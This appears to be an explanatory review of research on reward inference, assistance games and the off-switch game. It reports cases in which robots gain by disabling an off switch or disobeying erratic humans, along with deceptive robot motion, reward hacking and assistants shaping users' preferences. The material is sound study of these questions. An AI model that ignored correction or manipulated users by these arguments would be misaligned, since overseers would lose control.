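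How many examples people need depends on how they learn. An observer who reasoned perfectly would need only one, because the researchers could find a situation where every other candidate reward function would produce a slightly different path. Real people don't notice such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried several models of an inexact observer and tested them on 161 people, who picked the car's path from four options in new situations. The best model assumed that people rule out a reward function only if its path would look clearly different from the one they saw. Examples chosen with this model taught people significantly more than the single example chosen for a perfect observer (p = 0.025), but not significantly more than eight random situations (p = 0.23).

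The researchers then noticed that people who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind assumed that it always merged ahead, and did worse on such questions than people who had seen neither. Adding examples of every manoeuvre gave the method a barely significant advantage over random examples (p = 0.049), which would no longer be significant after any correction for the number of comparisons.

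The researchers in all these studies wrote the goal of communicating into the robot's objective by hand, so they had to decide how much communication was enough, just as someone has to choose λ for the nudging car. The runaway legibility score and the robot that people wanted to hit show what happens when the objective rewards clarity alone. A robot that communicated only because its partner's understanding helped with the task would have no reason to do so more than the task required. A designer can also reverse an objective written by hand, and Dragan and Srinivasa suggest using their method this way to generate deceptive motion.

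### When the model of people is wrong

All of these inferences rely on the approximately rational model. If people don't behave as it predicts, the robot may learn the wrong thing and become more confident of it with every observation.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested the approximately rational model, which counts similar routes as separate options. They asked people to choose between equally short routes to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group also saw two more routes on the right, similar to the first. The model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. Their alternative, LESS, divides each route's weight by the number of similar routes. It predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the result. The second group had only 37 people, who chose from drawings on a grid, but the older model's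 error is large.

The same mistake distorts what a robot learns. A robot using the older model learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible movements, and too much from an unusual one. Bobu and colleagues compared the two models by having twelve people guide a real robot arm through three household tasks. With one demonstration and a small sample of alternative movements, LESS gave more consistent answers in two of the tasks. When the demonstrations from all twelve people were pooled, the older model was more consistent. The experiment does not settle which model was more accurate, because consistent answers can still be wrong and nobody knew these people's true reward functions.

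Other errors can do more damage. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases. Irrational behaviour sometimes hindered the robot's inference of their goals, but it sometimes helped if the robot knew about the bias. Wrongly assuming that people were approximately rational did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A robot that assumes they are approximately rational infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

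A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper had no real chance to judge a cheaper product, a robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a most extreme case, in which the person's choice is actually the worst, under their true reward function, of the options the robot thinks they had. The robot then updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

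No model of people is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the robot's model but whose reward parameters are very far from the ones the robot infers. The proof constructs this person by making their behaviour differ from the model at exactly the actions the robot observed. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

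Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[D_KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true reward, π* is the person's actual behavior, and π̃ is the robot's model of that behavior. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π* and π̃ differ. Halving this divergence halves the limit on the expected squared error in the reward. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The researchers found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this assumption. They warn that anyone who relies on the limit when the assumption fails could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

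They tested the idea on a spacecraft-landing game, using demonstrations from ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved the robot's model of the players from near-perfect play towards how they actually played, the robot's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the hidden reward was a single number, and a robot would rarely have such a good record of someone's mistakes.

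Later work has extended the guarantees but has not removed the basic problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives error limits for finite data, but notes that the inferred reward may not be the person's real one if they don't make decisions the way the method assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several methods that allow for human error, including some of Dragan's, still assume that a person's behaviour stays the same over time. The paper develops a way to infer the rewards of people who are still learning.

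A November 2026 result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers people who are slightly mistaken about their objective, or whose actions are more random or less random than the robot expects. In new situations, a robot using the reward it learned from these people does about as well as they do, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The guarantee requires one reward function, close to the true one, to explain what the person does in every situation. A short-sighted person may not meet this condition, because they ignore the better reward when it is far away and go straight for it when it is near.

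## How does the paper connect to research on value alignment and assistance?

In Dragan's driving studies, the car has its own objective and infers the driver's reward function only to predict what the driver will do. A robot that helps someone also needs to infer the person's reward function because it should maximise that function itself. Dragan therefore treats the robot's objective as part of the person's hidden state. Writing the objective by hand instead can go badly wrong. For example, if an engineer rewards a vacuum robot for each piece of dirt it picks up, the robot can collect the most reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again all day.

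The two-player game becomes an assistance game with a small change. The person and the robot now share one reward function, r(x, u_R, u_H; θ), and only the person knows θ. The perfect-collaborator model also had a shared reward, but the robot knew what it was.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined this game and called it CIRL. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probabilities of moving between states, a set Θ of possible values of θ, the shared reward function, a starting distribution, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At the start, both players know how likely each θ is, but only the human sees the actual value. From then on, both see the states and each other's actions.

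Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the robot should help the person get what they want, not adopt their reward function as its own. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Second, CIRL gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Dragan compares such teachers to gymnastics coaches, who don't demonstrate a move the way they would perform it at the Olympics.

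In the researchers' example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this learns only that θ is below 0.5. If all values of θ were equally likely at the start, the robot's average estimate is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for the human whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or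 about 0.45 and 0.55.

The human in this example communicates only to increase the ordinary reward, and only when the gain outweighs the loss. Dragan would like robots to communicate the same way. In larger problems, though, the researchers couldn't compute the best lesson exactly, and they added a separate term to reward informative lessons. In a simulated grid world with 500 random reward functions, robots learned better from these lessons than from expert demonstrations on all three measures (p < 0.0001). The teachers were simulated too, and their lessons relied on knowing how the robot learned, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this well.

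Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies is easier in CIRL than in a general game with private information, where each partner has to consider everything the other might have seen. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. The two players can therefore be replaced by a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.45". With a single planner, the problem is a POMDP with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, for |S| world states and |Θ| possible rewards. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ.

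This makes the problem easier, but POMDPs are still hard to solve and the coordinator has a vast number of rules to choose from. The calculation also assumes that someone could program the human as well as the robot, which the researchers call "clearly infeasible in reality".

### When should a robot let itself be switched off?

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. Their robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. If π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the robot's incentive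 to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A rational human would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the incentive to wait is 6 − 2 = 4. The robot gains from the off switch because it learns from the human's decision whether the action was good.

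Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10ε = 6 − 10ε

This falls to 2 when ε reaches 40%, and beyond that the robot does better by ignoring the human. The threshold is 40% because that is the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer as long as the human makes fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is 95% sure should stop deferring to anyone who is wrong more than 5% of the time.

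Dragan writes that a robot has a positive incentive to accept orders when it treats them as information about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for a rational human and a robot that thinks the action could be either good or bad, but Dragan's overview leaves out the condition that the human is rational. If the human makes mistakes, the incentive can be negative. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

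They model human error with the formula π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), in which a larger β means a more erratic human. In the invented example, the human's error rate reaches 40% when β is about 25. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more worthwhile when the robot is more uncertain or the human is more discerning, and less worthwhile when the robot strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

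A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but the robot would then be less useful. The researchers found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in this game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U, and then decide for itself.

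### Orders and written rewards as evidence

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns from a series of human orders. It proves that a robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys, unless the human is perfectly rational. As in the off-switch game, a larger β means a more erratic human, and the robot eventually gains more by disobeying such a human. But the result depends on the robot's model including the features of the world that the human cares about. If a car's model includes speed and safety but not travel sickness, a queasy passenger's order to slow down on an empty road looks like a mistake. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed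 to but still did better than the always-obedient robot. The researchers suggest a trial period in which the robot always obeys and checks whether its model can explain each order. If the model often can't, the robot should keep obeying.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treated even a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava. The researchers' robot instead assumes that Alice chose a function that works well in the places she had in mind. Those places had no lava, so a function that penalised lava heavily would have worked equally well there, and the robot remains uncertain how Alice values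 lava. It then plans for the worst reward function it considers plausible and goes around. This worked in simulation, though less well when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The same caution would also make the robot go around an unexpected pot of gold. The formula for Alice's choice also contains a β, but there a larger β means a more competent designer, the opposite of its meaning in the studies of orders.

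### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, researchers tested assistance games on tiny problems, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Dragan, moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, a player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

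PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, and the shared score also depended on what the human did, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this reward could teach an assistant to stop the human from building.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero requires the rules and the score, but an assistant must act without being given the human's next action or the correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the human's actions and the correct blocks from what has happened so far, and the search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

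The method also needs a simulated human to train with, and the approximately rational model did badly in this role. The researchers tested several models on recordings of five people building houses. Two models designed only to maximise reward, one of them an approximation of the Boltzmann model, predicted people's actions far worse than a model trained to imitate people. These two models also built much faster than real people, and the assistants trained with them were the least helpful. The researchers chose a hybrid that searches for good moves but favours those a person would probably make.

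Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with three different assistants, without being told which was which. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a program that the researchers had trained to imitate an expert assistant. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too tall, the assistant could work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks. This is good evidence that assistance games can work in a complex setting. The researchers hope assistance games will eventually replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots, but they did not compare their method with it.

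### Faster inference and firmer guarantees

AssistanceZero needs extensive training because it can't solve its game exactly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) describes a class of games that a robot can solve quickly and exactly. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left to place, one each. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

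Suppose the robot assigns A a probability of 20%, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. Under ordinary IRL, someone who wanted B would have done this half the time, so the robot's probability for A rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or a third. It puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person couldn't have prevented this, because putting a block on top would have made B even more probable to the robot.

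Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person knows how an ordinary robot would reason. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. The method gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by signalling. The paperclip game doesn't meet the second condition, because the human has to give up 0.02 to teach the robot.

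The researchers did not test the method on people, who may not be signalling. If people who want B choose their move at random, the new robot misreads half of them. With the 20% starting belief, it builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary robot. If people signal, the new robot is never wrong, while the ordinary robot still builds the wrong shape for everyone who wants A.

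A person and a robot might instead learn to understand each other through practice. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, also from July, studied a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The researchers measure success by

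α · (reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (reward actually earned)

With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, their algorithms keep this shortfall to roughly T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but reducing the bound on it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as √T, and the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which is an open question. The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, so it better describes what two cooperating programs can achieve than what will happen when a person uses an assistant.

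### What if there is no fixed reward function to find?

All of this work assumes that the person has a reward function for the robot to discover. The Minecraft players had a goal because the researchers gave them a blueprint to copy. But people building their own house may not know what they want, and may change their minds as they build.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that the assumption is false for human values in general. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it can rank any two. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Spizzirri follows him and concludes that no such ranking can be complete. A robot could keep several objectives separate, but it would still have to weigh them against each other whenever it acted. More data about people's choices would not solve the problem either, because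 the same choice could express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and none of these establishes what the person ought to choose.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a robot could learn everything a person values, but a much weaker one to Dragan's examples. Someone who takes a mug from a robot wants to avoid straining their wrist, and a reward function describes that well enough. Spizzirri accepts that fixed objectives are often adequate for limited tasks under outside supervision. People also have to choose between liberty and equality without a common measure, so the need to make such choices isn't by itself an objection to robots.

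Spizzirri mainly objects to objectives that stop changing. Assistance games address this better than most methods because the robot keeps learning from what the person does, but they don't fully solve the problem. The designer still fixes the set of possible reward functions in advance, and the off-switch game shows that a robot that is nearly certain of what the person wants has little reason to defer to them.

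Changing preferences are easier to accommodate. The original CIRL definition keeps θ fixed, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it change from round to round. Their guarantees hold only if the changes don't depend on the players' actions. They also proved fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when those actions influence how θ changes.

Assistance is harder when a robot can change what people want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant chooses someone's music. Jazz gives them 5 units of enjoyment an evening and pop gives them 4, but after a month of pop they would get 8 from it. The assistant should play jazz if it goes by their present tastes, but pop if it goes by their later ones. If its reward is the person's enjoyment at the time, it has an incentive to change their tastes. An assistant whose model treats tastes as fixed wouldn't plan to do this, but one that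 learned by trial and error from listeners' ratings could still do so, because the ratings would rise as tastes changed.

Asking for permission may not help. Spizzirri describes an assistant whose close rapport with its users leads them to approve things they would otherwise have refused. The best reply is probably to model the robot's influence explicitly and judge its plans by preferences it hasn't shaped. This would remove the incentive in the music example, but it would also count against a teacher who helps someone enjoy jazz for the first time. Someone has to decide which changes are welcome, and they can't do so from the person's behaviour after the change.
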